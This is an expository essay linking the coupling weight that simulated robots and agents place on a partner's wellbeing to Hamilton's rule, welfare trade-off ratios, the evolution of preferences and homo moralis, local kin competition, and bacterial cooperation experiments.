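This ratio can take any positive value. When two robots of equal importance have to swap places, they find a way around each other where selfish robots would deadlock. When one is less important, it backs away from its own goal and takes the longer detour. In a simulation with eight robots, one had an importance of a million, another had a thousand, and the other six had 1. Each of those six weighted the top robot's progress a million times as heavily as its own, and the top robot weighted each of theirs a millionth as heavily as its own.

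Coupling strength differs from relatedness in more than numerical size. Suppose two robots have importance 1 and 4, and call their progress P₁ and P₂. The first robot's coupled score is P₁ + 4P₂, and the second's is P₂ + P₁/4, which is a quarter of the first's. No two relatives weight each other by 4 and 1/4 in this way. Because the scores are proportional, the two robots rank every outcome the same way and never have a conflict of interest. Full siblings, with r = 1/2, do have conflicts of interest because each counts itself twice as heavily as the other. If a piece of food is worth the same to both, selection favors a tendency in each to take it.

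Because all the robots work toward one total, Butler and Egerstedt can prove that the team's importance-weighted progress converges even while some robots move away from their goals. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (Butler, Certório and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for robots that map dangerous ground. In one simulation, two robots had a value of 40 and two had a value of 15, so a low-value robot gave a high-value teammate a weight of 2.67 and got 0.375 in return. The low-value robots did more of the exploration near hazards. Over 50 trials with five mixes of values and risk tolerances, the altruistic teams mapped the area about as well as selfish ones, and their robots kept farther apart. In teams with high or mixed values, the altruistic planner also reduced the total risk weighted by each robot's value.

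These engineers use "relatedness" to mean a coupling strength that they choose and build into each robot's decision rule. When a cheap robot wrecks itself for an expensive one, self-sacrificing robots don't become rarer in the next team, because the engineers decide what to build. Hamilton's rule gives them a useful formula for trading off costs and benefits, but their results are not evidence that selection would preserve the behavior.

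### The weight people give to others

Evolutionary psychologists use the term "welfare trade-off ratio" for the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. Suppose you would give up $30 so that a friend gets $50, but you would not give up $40. Your ratio toward that friend is then between 0.6 and 0.8. This ratio is the closest human counterpart of w because it belongs to one person, can differ from the friend's ratio toward you, and determines particular acts.

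People cannot perceive relatedness directly, so kinship can affect this weight only through cues. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides looked for the cues people use to recognize siblings in *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007). An older child can watch its mother care for a newborn, but a younger child never saw the older one's infancy and has to rely on another cue, such as how many years they have lived together. The researchers asked people how many favors they did for a sibling and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. More years of living together went with more altruism among people who hadn't seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby, but made little difference among those who had.

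The same two cues also predicted people's aversion to sex with the sibling. This counts against the simpler explanation that people grow fond of whoever they live with, since fondness alone wouldn't produce the aversion. The study is correlational, but it supports the existence of a mechanism that estimates kinship from cues and uses the estimate to guide several kinds of behavior.

Such a weight follows the cues even when they are misleading. Two unrelated children who grow up together may treat each other as siblings. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that kin terms and extreme shared rituals can falsely signal a common fate, and that in modern conditions they may lead people to sacrifice themselves, even through suicide bombing. In such a case w is very high without the relatedness or stake that would justify it.

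*Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* notes that people cannot observe their stake in others with certainty either in any given relationship, so researchers use questionnaires to measure how closely people believe their fates are tied. A single psychological weight may therefore respond to guesses about two different evolutionary quantities, r and s, and an observer couldn't tell from the weight alone which one it was tracking. Yoshida and Man's agents have no such mechanism, and their w stays at 0.5 whoever the partner is.

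### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

The comparison so far has used fixed costs and benefits that add up. When they do not, w and r stop having the same threshold. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the threshold for w was 1/4 or 2/3, depending on the partner's move. The condition for selection is different. van Veelen adds a term for the interaction, I, which is the extra gain or loss when both parties help:

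rB + r₂I > C, where r₂ = r + (1 − r)p

Here p is the share of cooperators in the population. Two defectors get 1 point each. Compared with that, a lone cooperator loses 1 point and gives its partner 4 more, so the cost C is 1 and the benefit B is 4. If these effects added up, two cooperators would get 4 points each. They get 3, so the deviation from additivity, I, is −1. When cooperators are rare, p is close to 0 and selection favors them if r is above 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, p is close to 1 and r must be above 1/2.

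The thresholds are 1/4 and 2/3 for coupling strength w, but 1/3 and 1/2 for relatedness r. They differ because a coupled agent takes its partner's move as given, whereas relatedness ties the partner's move to the agent's own, since among rare cooperators r is also the chance of meeting another cooperator. If I = 0, all four thresholds reduce to C/B, and the analogy is exact in form.

Many biologists would not accept that rB > C needs an extra term, because they define B and C by regression, which fits a straight line to data. In *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, the cost and benefit come from the slopes that relate an individual's fitness to its own genes and to those of its social partners. Van Veelen (2018) explains in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* that the rule cannot fail when B and C are defined this way. It can fail under the counterfactual definition, which uses the difference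 between what happens when an individual helps and what would have happened otherwise.

A coupled agent's costs and benefits are counterfactual, because the agent compares the result of passing the food with the result of eating it. The analogy with w therefore depends on the version of Hamilton's rule that has exceptions. Biologists who call the rule fully general are usually defending the other version.

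The journal eLife published the referees' reports on van Veelen's 2025 paper. One referee defended the standard rule, writing that it is already exact, so adding terms to improve its fit makes no sense. Another largely agreed with van Veelen, but pointed out that supporters of the regression version say they are only describing a population. This referee thought problems arise when they go on to make predictions or causal claims. van Veelen accepts that the standard rule always gets the direction of selection right, but objects that where effects interact, its B and C change with the makeup of the population and no longer measure the behavior's effects. Allen adds that the regression version yields no new predictions, because one must know how the trait's frequency changed before fitting the line. He says that van Veelen's rule doesn't predict the outcome either, but describes it in more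 meaningful terms.

Wild and West defend the standard theory differently. If selection is weak (the trait has only a small effect on fitness), they can divide the interaction equally between the two parties and keep a single r. Leaving aside competition between neighbors, the prisoner's dilemma then has C = 1.5 and B = 3.5, with a threshold of 3/7. van Veelen's condition gives the same threshold when half the population cooperates, but the two approaches give different thresholds as cooperators become rarer or more common.

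Wild and West mainly criticize a proposal by the biologists Fromhage and Jennions to measure an individual's success by adding the help it gives to relatives, weighted by r, to all of its own offspring, including those it owes to help from others. This measure counts some offspring twice. For full siblings, altruism would appear to spread when B > C, but the correct condition is B/2 > C. If an individual gives up 2 offspring (C) to help a sibling have 3 more (B), the measure wrongly predicts that selection favors helping.

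A coupled drive similarly adds a share of the partner's whole state to the agent's own whole state, including any food the partner has supplied. This doesn't distort the agent's choices, because they depend only on differences between the outcomes of its actions, and food it has already received is the same whichever action it takes. But the total doesn't measure evolutionary success, since two agents that feed each other can both have a low coupled drive while selection is removing their kind from the population.

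## What coupling strength does selection favor?

Suppose that agents inherit their coupling strength, w, from a parent, with occasional small changes, and that more successful agents leave more copies. Selection can then raise or lower w. The costs, benefits and payoffs below are all in units of copies, and the agents weigh copies too, so there is no mismatch between drive units and copies.

### When nobody responds to the weight

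This example is invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Agents meet in pairs and sometimes get a chance to help. Helping always gives the partner one copy (B = 1), while C varies from chance to chance and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. An agent with coupling strength w helps whenever C/B is below w.

Such an agent takes a fraction w of its chances, so its partner gains w per chance on average. The chances it takes cost w/2 each on average, so it pays w × w/2 per chance. With the partner's gain discounted by r, the net effect on the trait's spread is

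rw − w²/2

| w | Net effect if r = 0.25 | Net effect if r = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | −0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | −0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.250 | −0.500 |

Raising w slightly makes an agent accept more chances to help, each of which lowers its own payoff by about w and brings a benefit that counts for r. The net effect grows while w is below r and is highest at w = r. With r = 0.25, an agent with a weight of 0.5 does no better than a selfish one, because the net losses from acts that lower its payoff by more than 0.25 cancel the net gains from the rest. With random matching, r is zero, so selection acts against any positive weight.

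For any two weights, the type with the higher of these numbers spreads, whichever was common at the start, because both types get the same help from the rest of the population. Selection doesn't maximize the average gain, though. At r = 0.25, it would bring the weight down from 1 to 0.25, even though each agent would gain 0.5 copies per chance if all had w = 1 and only 0.22 if all had w = 0.25.

Selection favors w = r for any distribution of costs, provided that some chances to help have a cost ratio C/B close to r. If the only cost ratios were 0.1 and 1, as for a fed Possessor that looks one step ahead, every weight between 0.1 and 1 would produce the same behavior, so selection would not favor any of them over the others.

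A more serious restriction is that the partner in this case behaves the same way whatever the helper's weight is.

### When partners know each other's weights

An agent that knows its partner's weight can anticipate what the partner will do and adjust its own effort. The direction of the adjustment depends on the task. If two agents can both feed an immobilized third, the second delivery does less good than the first, so more effort by one makes the other want to do less. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. Efforts are strategic complements if more by one makes the other want to do more. Akçay's *Evolution of motivations and behavioral responses* gives the example of two animals mobbing a predator.

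Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, concluded that altruism's stability depends on which of the two kinds of interaction the agents face. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, extended the analysis to a wide range of pairwise interactions and to non-random matching. In their model, each individual inherits a weight on the other's payoff, the two settle on efforts that neither wants to change, and selection acts on the resulting payoffs. Alger and Weibull found less cooperation than Hamilton's rule predicts when efforts are substitutes, and more when they are complements.

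Alger and Weibull state in *Evolutionary Stability, Cooperation, and Hamilton's Rule* that a stable weight equals r when the agents' efforts are independent, meaning that one agent's effort does not change what further effort is worth to the other. A stable weight is below r when the efforts are substitutes and above r when they are complements.

To see why, suppose everyone in a population has weight w, and one agent's weight rises slightly, so that it puts in a little more effort. Choose units so that this extra effort raises the partner's payoff by 1. The agent loses w, because an agent with weight w adds effort until its own marginal loss is w times the partner's marginal gain. The partner responds by changing its own effort by ρ units, which changes the agent's payoff by ρ. This response is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

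With probability r, the partner has the same higher weight and adds a unit of its own accord. That unit brings the agent 1, and the agent responds to it with ρ more units, which cost wρ. The total effect on the agent is

−w + ρ + r(1 − wρ)

A weight can be stable only where this is zero, which gives

w = (r + ρ) / (1 + rρ)

If ρ is zero, w equals r. If r is zero, w equals ρ, so selection can favor a weight on the partner's payoff even when agents meet at random. When r and ρ are both small, w is close to r + ρ. This resembles the earlier condition (r + s)B > C, because the partner's response returns part of the benefit to the helper, just as a stake does.

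### A two-player example

The game that Bester and Güth studied shows this with numbers. Two players choose efforts x and y, and the first one's payoff is

x(m + ky − x)

Here m is a positive constant, and k determines how the partner's effort affects the payoff. If k is positive, each player's effort helps the other and the efforts are complements. If k is negative, each player's effort harms the other and the efforts are substitutes.

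A player with weight w does best by choosing x = m/2 + k(1 + w)y/2. Its effort therefore changes by k(1 + w)/2 for each unit of the partner's effort, and this is ρ. With random matching the stable weight equals ρ, so w = k(1 + w)/2, which gives

w = k / (2 − k)

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits this solution to the economist Alex Possajennikov, who extended Bester and Güth's result to negative values of k. The paper also describes the stable weight as a commitment device, because knowing the weight leads the other player to respond favorably.

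At k = 0.5 the stable weight is 1/3. At k = −0.5 it is −0.2, so the stable agent is spiteful and will accept a small loss to reduce its partner's payoff. Setting m to 12 gives these payoffs:

| | k = 0.5 (stable w = 1/3) | k = −0.5 (stable w = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent paired with a selfish agent | 64.00 | 23.04 |
| Stable type paired with a selfish agent | 64.26 | 23.14 |
| Selfish agent paired with the stable type | 66.94 | 22.44 |
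| Stable type paired with its own type | 67.50 | 22.50 |

When efforts are complements, a lone altruist among selfish agents gets 64.26. Its selfish partner gets more, 66.94, but nearly all selfish agents are paired with each other and get 64, so altruism spreads. Once altruists are common, they get 67.5, while a rare selfish agent gets only 66.94. Selfish agents do worse on average because their partners know they will put in less effort, and so put in less themselves.

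With substitutes, the spiteful type spreads and then persists in the same way, although everyone ends up with 22.5 instead of 23.04. A spiteful agent works harder than a selfish one because its effort harms the partner, and the partner responds by working less.

Relatedness shifts both weights. For siblings (r = 1/2), the formula gives a stable weight of 0.77 at k = 0.5 and 0.23 at k = −0.5. Hamilton's rule applied directly to efforts would give 0.5 in both cases.

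Spite can also be stable where effort helps the partner. *Public goods games, altruism, and evolution* (Alger, 2010) analyzes a public goods game in which the stable weight is always below the degree of assortment. With random matching that weight is negative, and even selfishness needs some assortment to be stable. In the formula, w is zero when r = −ρ, so if a partner cuts its contribution by 0.2 for every extra unit it receives, r must reach 0.2 before selection stops favoring spite. *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution* (Alger and Weibull, 2009) similarly finds a stable weight below relatedness for siblings who work to produce output and can share it with each other.

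### Motives that make the partner respond

In all these models, the agent adds a fixed fraction of the partner's payoff to its own. A 2009 paper by Akçay and colleagues, *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, uses a different kind of motive. Akçay explains it with two capuchin monkeys, one with apples and the other with carrots. Each can give the other some of its food, and its payoff is the square root of what it receives minus the square of what it gives. Whatever it receives, a monkey therefore gets the highest payoff by giving nothing.

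Each monkey adjusts its gift in whatever direction increases an internal reward, which is its own payoff multiplied by the βth power of its partner's payoff. A monkey with β = 0 is selfish, and one with β = 1 weights both payoffs equally. They stop adjusting when neither can increase its reward, and selection on β then depends on their payoffs at that point.

With no relatedness, the stable β is 0.3246. Each monkey then gives away 0.19 and ends with a payoff of 0.40. Two selfish monkeys would get nothing, and two equally generous ones could get at most 0.47 each.

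Each monkey's gift affects payoffs independently of the other's, so if the monkeys added a fraction of the partner's payoff to their own, the only stable fraction would be zero. The product works differently because its weight on the partner's payoff varies, equaling β times the ratio of the monkey's own payoff to the partner's. When one monkey gives more, it becomes poorer and the other richer, so the other puts more weight on its partner's payoff and gives more in return.

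Homeostatic coupling could have a similar effect. With a squared drive, food matters less to an agent that has just been fed and more to the agent that gave its own food away. A fed agent therefore has more reason to help its helper, even though w is constant. This might let coupling persist without relatedness in a task where each agent has something the other needs. It could not do so in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, because the Partner had nothing to give.

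Akçay points out that relatedness and behavioral responses play the same role in the condition for cooperation to evolve. Exchanging r and ρ likewise leaves w unchanged. If either is 1, w is 1, and if both are 0.5, w is 0.8. The stable β is higher still when payoffs are complementary, for example when growth requires both apples and carrots, so that having more of one makes the other more valuable. Akçay does not call the monkey's generosity altruism in the evolutionary sense, because the monkey benefits overall.

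### When weights are hidden

A weight can't influence a partner that doesn't know about it. In the earlier example of a lone altruist among selfish agents with k = 0.5, a partner that mistakes the altruist for another selfish agent puts in an effort of 8. The altruist puts in 8.67 and gets 63.56, which is less than the 64 that selfish agents get. It got 64.26 when its partner knew its weight.

*On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* (Possajennikov) found that only selfish preferences are stable under incomplete information, and the result holds well beyond this type of game. Gamba (2011) reviews the main papers in *On the Evolution of Preferences*. Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) showed that when preferences are hidden, selection favors those that match material payoffs. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed a much wider range of preferences and found that selfish mutants can destabilize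 any outcome that would not be an equilibrium among selfish players, even if players occasionally learn each other's preferences.

*Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2020) lists the conditions for these results. The population must be very large and uniform, with offspring that are clones of their parent. Individuals must meet at random and have correct beliefs about the population as a whole, but they must not know the preferences of the individual they meet. A large pool of copied software agents, matched at random and unable to inspect one another, could come close to meeting these conditions.

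Gamba drops the condition of correct beliefs. In her example, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue:

| Where the game ends | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Second player stops | 0 | 2 |
| First player stops at the second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 4 |

Altruists want the largest total and always continue. Selfish players expect others to stop, so they stop at their first opportunity. Because stopping ends the game, they never learn how often the other player would have continued, and they keep their mistaken belief however many rounds they play. Altruists who meet one another collect the largest total. If each player is equally likely to move first or second, altruists do better on average than selfish players once they make up more than a quarter of the population. A learning agent that stops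 exploring too early could keep a mistaken belief in the same way.

With assortment, hiding the weights removes the response ρ from the formula, which leaves w = r. Alger and Weibull note that biologists usually model the evolution of actions, which in effect assumes that individuals don't know each other's inclinations or don't use the knowledge. That assumption helps explain why Hamilton's rule needs no term for the partner's response.

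### A motive that is not a weight on the partner

An agent with a hidden motive need not have a weight on its partner's payoff at all. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, allowed nearly any motive and found a different one to be stable:

(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the payoff to an agent that does x while its partner does y. The first term is the agent's own payoff, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner also did x. Neither term includes the partner's actual payoff. Alger and Weibull call an agent with this motive *homo moralis* and κ its degree of morality. The agent is selfish at κ = 0, and at κ = 1 it follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act.

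The stable degree of morality equals r. Suppose residents do y and a few mutants do x. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − r and another mutant with probability r, so its expected payoff is the expression above with κ = r. Residents with κ = r already do what would be best for a rare mutant, so no mutant can do better by acting differently.

This motive often leads to the same behavior as coupling. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, chance makes one of two individuals rich and the other poor, and the rich one can share. *Homo moralis* chooses a sharing rule that would serve it well in either position, so it gives until a further unit is worth 1/κ times as much to the recipient as to the giver.

 

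A coupled agent with w = κ stops giving at the same point. If reproductive success falls with the square of the energy shortfall and κ is 0.5, a giver that starts out well fed stops when its own shortfall is half its partner's.

The two motives also agree in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is below 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is above 2/3, and coupling strength has the same two thresholds. At κ = 0.5, *Homo moralis* cooperates two thirds of the time, and so do two coupled agents with w = 0.5 if they use the same mixed strategy.

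The effects of w and κ differ when a pair does best by choosing different actions. Suppose that two agents get nothing if they choose the same action, but if they choose differently, the one that does A gets 2 and the one that does B gets 1. A visitor arrives in a country where everyone does A. A selfish visitor does B, and so does a visitor with w = 1. A visitor with κ = 1 chooses the strategy that would be best if both agents used it, which is to flip a coin, so half the time it does A and both get nothing.

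Akdeniz and colleagues dispute that morality beats altruism in such cases. They point out that *homo moralis* can satisfy the definition of stability simply because no equilibrium exists, leaving no payoffs to compare. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2020) also gives a counterexample to the 2013 theorem. In its game, two players contribute to a common good, and the larger contribution counts for more. With r = 1/2, *homo moralis* always contributes 1.5 and gets 3.75. A mutant that switches at random between 1.45 and 1.55 can invade because the contributions in its pairs are sometimes unequal, which raises its payoff to about 3.7512.

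Akdeniz and colleagues show that the theorem holds if the mutants that can appear are restricted. They also show that when agents can randomize, any stable preference leads to the same behavior as altruism with a weight equal to assortment. This makes w = r a better answer for hidden weights than the 2013 result suggests. But because the finding is about behavior, it does not show that agents must be motivated by a weight on their partner's payoff.

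The assumption that motives are hidden may not fit people well. Akdeniz and colleagues note that people are better than other animals at working out what others want, and that human morality extends to unrelated individuals.

Alger and colleagues derive assortment from limited migration between groups, which also makes neighbors compete with one another. The stable motive then includes self-interest, the Kantian term, and a weight on neighbors' material payoffs. This weight is negative when conflict between groups is unlikely and positive when the risk of conflict is high, and its magnitude depends partly on group size.

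### Can simpler agents displace coupled ones?

The models with known weights assume that every agent calculates its best response to its partner. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds agents that commit to a fixed action and ignore their partner's preferences. With these agents included, a population that always plays the selfish equilibrium can also persist, so other-regarding preferences are no longer the only stable outcome. No strategy is then evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because several do equally well against one another.

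The game with k = 0.5 and m = 12 shows how coupling could be lost. Two agents with the stable weight of 1/3 each put in an effort of 9 and get a payoff of 67.5. An agent that always puts in 9, without considering its partner, also gets 67.5. If calculating a response reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, fixed-effort agents do better and replace the coupled ones.

But a partner that always puts in 9 no longer reduces its effort when the other agent does, so the most profitable reply is 8.25, which brings 68.06. Agents that put in less can therefore invade until everyone puts in 8, the selfish equilibrium, and gets 64. With a penalty for complexity, this fixed selfish action is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single game.

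The result changes when agents play many different games, because a fixed-action agent needs a separate number for each game, while a coupled agent can apply the same weight to all of them. In numerical experiments, a large enough penalty on game-specific numbers led the population back to agents that calculate their responses and have other-regarding preferences. The same penalty also disadvantages mutants that copy the residents' behavior but cooperate when they recognize one another, because their strategy is more complicated.

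This reply implies that selection favors coupling in agents that face varied situations, where a separate rule for each would take many resources. The weight need not be positive, though. In the experiments, which assumed that agents know each other's preferences, whether altruism or spite evolved, and how strongly, depended on the mix of games. An agent has to use the same weight in all of them, including games where the stable weight would be 1/3 and games where it would be −0.2.

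## Does helping survive when resources are scarce?

Food was never really short in Yoshida and Man's tasks, where one agent could feed two with time to spare. A shortage can stop agents from helping even if their coupling strengths don't change, either because a hungry helper eats instead or because it can't deliver enough food to matter. Over generations, a shortage can also change which coupling strengths persist.

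### When a hungry agent still helps

The drive in Yoshida and Man's walking task is the square of the energy level. Let x be an agent's own deficit, meaning its distance below the set point, let y be its partner's deficit, and let f be the energy in a piece of food. Eating lowers the agent's own drive by C, and passing lowers the partner's drive by B:

C = x² − (x − f)² = 2fx − f²

B = y² − (y − f)² = 2fy − f²

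Putting these into wB > C and dividing by 2f gives

x − f/2 < w(y − f/2)

If the pieces of food are small, the f/2 terms hardly matter and the condition becomes x < wy. An agent with w = 0.5 therefore helps if its own deficit is less than about half its partner's.

Suppose that w is 0.5, a piece of food is worth 0.1 and the partner's deficit is 0.6, so that B is 0.11 and wB is 0.055. An agent with a deficit of 0.2 has a C of 0.03, so it passes the food. At a deficit of 0.4, C is 0.07, so the agent eats. The agent switches from passing to eating at a deficit of exactly 0.325, slightly above the 0.3 that the small-food rule gives.

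Whether the helper passes food depends on the ratio of its own deficit to the recipient's. If a shortage raises these deficits from 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.9, the ratio stays at one third and the helper still passes the food. A shortage that affects only the helper raises the ratio and soon ends the help.

Real hunger seldom grows in proportion, though. When two agents burn energy at the same rate, their deficits grow by the same amount, so the ratio between them moves closer to 1. If both deficits grow by 0.25, to 0.45 and 0.85, the agent with w = 0.5 is exactly indifferent between eating and helping, and beyond that point it eats. At the 0.003 per step that Yoshida and Man's agents burn, this takes about 83 steps without food. For any w below 1, an agent stops helping if a famine hits both agents equally and lasts long enough, unless its partner dies first.

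Foresight is also less useful in a famine. In the earlier food-sharing task, a Possessor could eat one piece and pass the next, but if no second piece is coming, it has to choose who goes without food.

Now suppose that food in the walking task arrives at half the rate the pair needs, one piece every 33 steps, and ignore the walking. Both agents start at the set point, and the helper follows the small-food rule:

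| Coupling strength | Step at which the partner starves | Helper's energy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | about 0 |
| 0.5 | about 500 | about −0.5 |
| 1 | about 667 | about −1 |

There is enough food to keep one agent alive indefinitely. At w = 1, the partner lives twice as long as it would with a selfish companion (w = 0), but the helper starves at about the same time. At w = 0.5, the helper outlives its partner but loses half its reserves. Yoshida and Man measured how long both agents stayed alive. Of the three values, w = 1 would be the best by that measure but the worst by the number of survivors.

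### When help is out of reach

The settings of the walking task also limit what any coupling strength can achieve. The helper needs ten steps to feed its partner and return, and two more to feed itself. Each agent can therefore gain 0.1 every twelve steps, which sustains both only if each burns no more than 0.1/12, or 0.0083, per step. This limit is nearly three times the actual burn rate. At burn rates between 0.0083 and 0.05, the helper could keep itself alive but not both agents.

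Sanyal varied this kind of burden in the corridor task, where the agent has to fetch food and carry it to its partner. Sanyal tested five coupling strengths (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) at each of three "metabolic loads". A single load setting determines how much energy the agent uses to stay alive, how much it uses to move and how much it gains from food. The agent helped at every coupling strength from 0.25 upward when the load was low, but at none of the five when the load was medium or high.

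Sanyal also scored each pair by the energy of whichever agent was worse off, averaged over the run and expressed as a fraction of the set point. In the main corridor test, this score was 0.33 with helping and 0.15 without. In the sweep it was about 0.04 at medium load and 0.02 at high load.

Stronger coupling was not always better at low load either, because the pair's score did not rise steadily with it and the helper's energy loss increased sharply at the strongest setting. The agent already helped at a coupling of 0.25, so stronger coupling could add little benefit, and it made the helper more likely to deplete its own energy.

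Sanyal describes the failure at higher loads as a limit on feasibility, but the sweep doesn't show whether the helper was unable or unwilling to help. The agent plans ten steps ahead, and at low load it hands over the food at the ninth step, which leaves little time within the plan for the partner to benefit. At a higher load, perhaps no ten-step plan would have done the partner any good. Or perhaps a delivery would have worked, but the helper would have lost more than a coupling strength of 1 could justify. To separate these explanations, one could force the helper through the whole delivery at medium load to see whether the partner gains, and try coupling strengths above 1. It would also help to vary three things separately: how much living depletes an agent, how much moving depletes it, and how much food restores it.

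### When neighbors compete for the same places

If help lets the recipient survive and leave more offspring, but places to live are limited, those offspring take places from others. The helper's trait gains little if the displaced individuals are as closely related to the helper as the offspring that replace them.

Hamilton gave the example of unborn siblings, which share a fixed supply of resources from their mother, so what one gains another loses. Platt and Bever explain in *Kin competition and the evolution of cooperation* that help between such siblings is therefore unlikely to evolve, despite their close kinship.

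Animals that stay near their birthplace live mostly among relatives, which should make it easier for helping to evolve, but they also compete with those relatives. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, calculated how these two effects balance in a population divided into patches, with N breeding females on each. A female who helps has C fewer offspring, while the females on her patch, including her, have B more in total. The mothers then die. Each daughter stays with probability z or moves to a distant patch, and the daughters then on each patch compete for its N breeding places.

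In the asexual version of the model, let R be the helper's relatedness to a random youngster born on her patch, counting her own. Helping adds B − C youngsters to the patch. A fraction z of them stay, and each of these displaces a competitor that was itself born on the patch with probability z. The total effect on the helper's trait is

−C + BR − z²(B − C)R

R also depends on how many daughters stay. Two youngsters from the same patch are sisters with probability 1/N, and otherwise they are related only if both their mothers were born there:

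R = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)z²R

When we substitute this into the total, z drops out, and selection favors helping only if

B/N > C

B/N is the helper's own share of the benefit. She should therefore help only when she herself gains on balance, as if her neighbors were unrelated to her.

With four breeders on a patch and nine daughters in ten staying, relatedness R is 0.64. If the cost C is 1 and the benefit B is 3, the benefit weighted by relatedness is 1.91. This is well above the cost, so Hamilton's rule favors helping if competition is ignored. But subtracting both the cost and the 1.03 lost to competition leaves a total of −0.12. If only half the daughters stay, competition is weaker, but R falls to 0.31 and the total is −0.23. At either rate, B has to exceed 4 before helping spreads.

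Taylor was explaining a computer simulation in which breeders lived on a grid and their young settled nearby. The result was the same at every rate of dispersal. Altruists formed clusters, but the clusters could not export their extra offspring, and selfish neighbors easily invaded them.

The cancellation depends on when the help happens. Suppose each of the four mothers has five young, and the young help one another just before they disperse. Selection then favors help if B is more than 4C. Each helper gets back a twentieth of B, so a youngster that gives up 1 to produce a benefit of 5 gets back only 0.25, which makes the help altruistic. This altruism can spread because many recipients leave before they can compete with the helper's kin.

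For competition that is partly local, Kanwal and Gardner (2022), in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*, give a corrected form of Hamilton's rule. Let a be the share of competition that takes place among neighbors, from 0 to 1. Selection favors helping when

C/B < (r − ar) / (1 − ar)

This is the earlier formula for relatedness with ar in place of the population average, which fits the advice in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) to measure relatedness against local competitors. The highest cost-benefit ratio at which selection favors help is then:

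| Local share of competition (a) | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This changes the coupling strength that selection favors. When partners do not respond to an agent's weight, selection favors a weight of r under global competition and the corresponding entry in the table under local competition. Suppose that r is 0.5 and that relieving a unit of drive is worth the same number of copies to both agents. The agent with a deficit of 0.2, whose partner's deficit is 0.6, has a helping threshold of 0.03/0.11, or 0.27. If competition were global, selection would give it a weight of 0.5, and it would pass the food. If 80 percent of competition were local, its weight would be 0.17, and it would eat the food. The agents' deficits are the same in both cases, and the only difference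 is who loses a place when the partner does well.

In many fig wasp species, competition between males is fully local because they are wingless and mate only with females from their own fruit. In some of these species the males fight with huge mandibles, and one may bite off another's head. West, Pen and Griffin report in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that the level of injury across species shows no significant relationship with how closely related the competing males are. The corrected rule predicts this at a = 1, but it is fairly weak evidence because noisy data would also produce no correlation.

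### A test with bacteria

In nature, relatedness and local competition tend to rise together, because both increase when organisms stay near where they were born. Platt and Bever cite a 2004 experiment that varied them separately in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that releases iron-collecting molecules called siderophores. Producers use resources to make siderophores, but any neighboring cell can use the iron. A mutant that makes none of the main siderophore saves those resources and still benefits from the iron.

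Each population occupied 12 tubes in which iron was hard to obtain, and began with equal numbers of producers and mutants. The researchers started each tube from a single clone for high relatedness and from two clones for low relatedness. They made competition more global by pooling the tubes and picking the next founders at random, so tubes that had grown well contributed more founders. They made it more local by taking the same number of founders from every tube, however well it had grown. They ran four populations under each of the four combinations of relatedness and competition, for six transfers, or about 42 bacterial generations.

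Producers did better when relatedness was high and when competition was global. Relatedness mattered less under local competition, as the corrected rule predicts, but this interaction was the weakest of the three effects (P = 0.019, against P < 0.0001 for each of the others). Together the three effects explained 94 percent of the variation in the producers' share. Of the four combinations of relatedness and competition, producers increased significantly only under high relatedness and global competition. Mutants increased in two others, and neither type changed significantly in the fourth.

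All 16 populations had the same shortage of iron. Whether producers spread depended on the makeup of the tubes and on whether a productive tube could leave more descendants than a poor one.

*Resource supply and the evolution of public-goods cooperation in bacteria* (Brockhurst, Buckling and colleagues, 2008) varied the amount of food instead. The experiment put producers and mutants of the same species together at four levels of nutrients other than iron. The producers' fitness relative to the mutants rose with the food supply, but they never became fitter than the mutants. Competition took place only within tubes, so more food could reduce the producers' disadvantage without eliminating it.

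Brockhurst and colleagues also studied a second species, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Some of its cells make a polymer that holds a film together at the surface of the liquid, where there is more oxygen. After 16 days at five nutrient levels, from an eighth of the standard concentration to double it, the share of film builders was highest where food was most plentiful. The researchers then grew builders and non-builders in shaken tubes, where no film can form and making the polymer slows growth without any benefit. The builders grew better relative to the non-builders as food increased, so making the polymer held them back less. Extra food adds less and less to growth, so a well-fed cell loses little by using some of it to help others. The squared drive has the same property, since C is small when an agent's own deficit is small.

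One kind of cheat, cells that lived in the film without helping to build it, was most common at intermediate food levels. Brockhurst and colleagues explain this by two opposing effects of more food. It made populations denser and competition for oxygen stronger, which increased the benefit of living in the film, but it also reduced how much a cell saved by not building.

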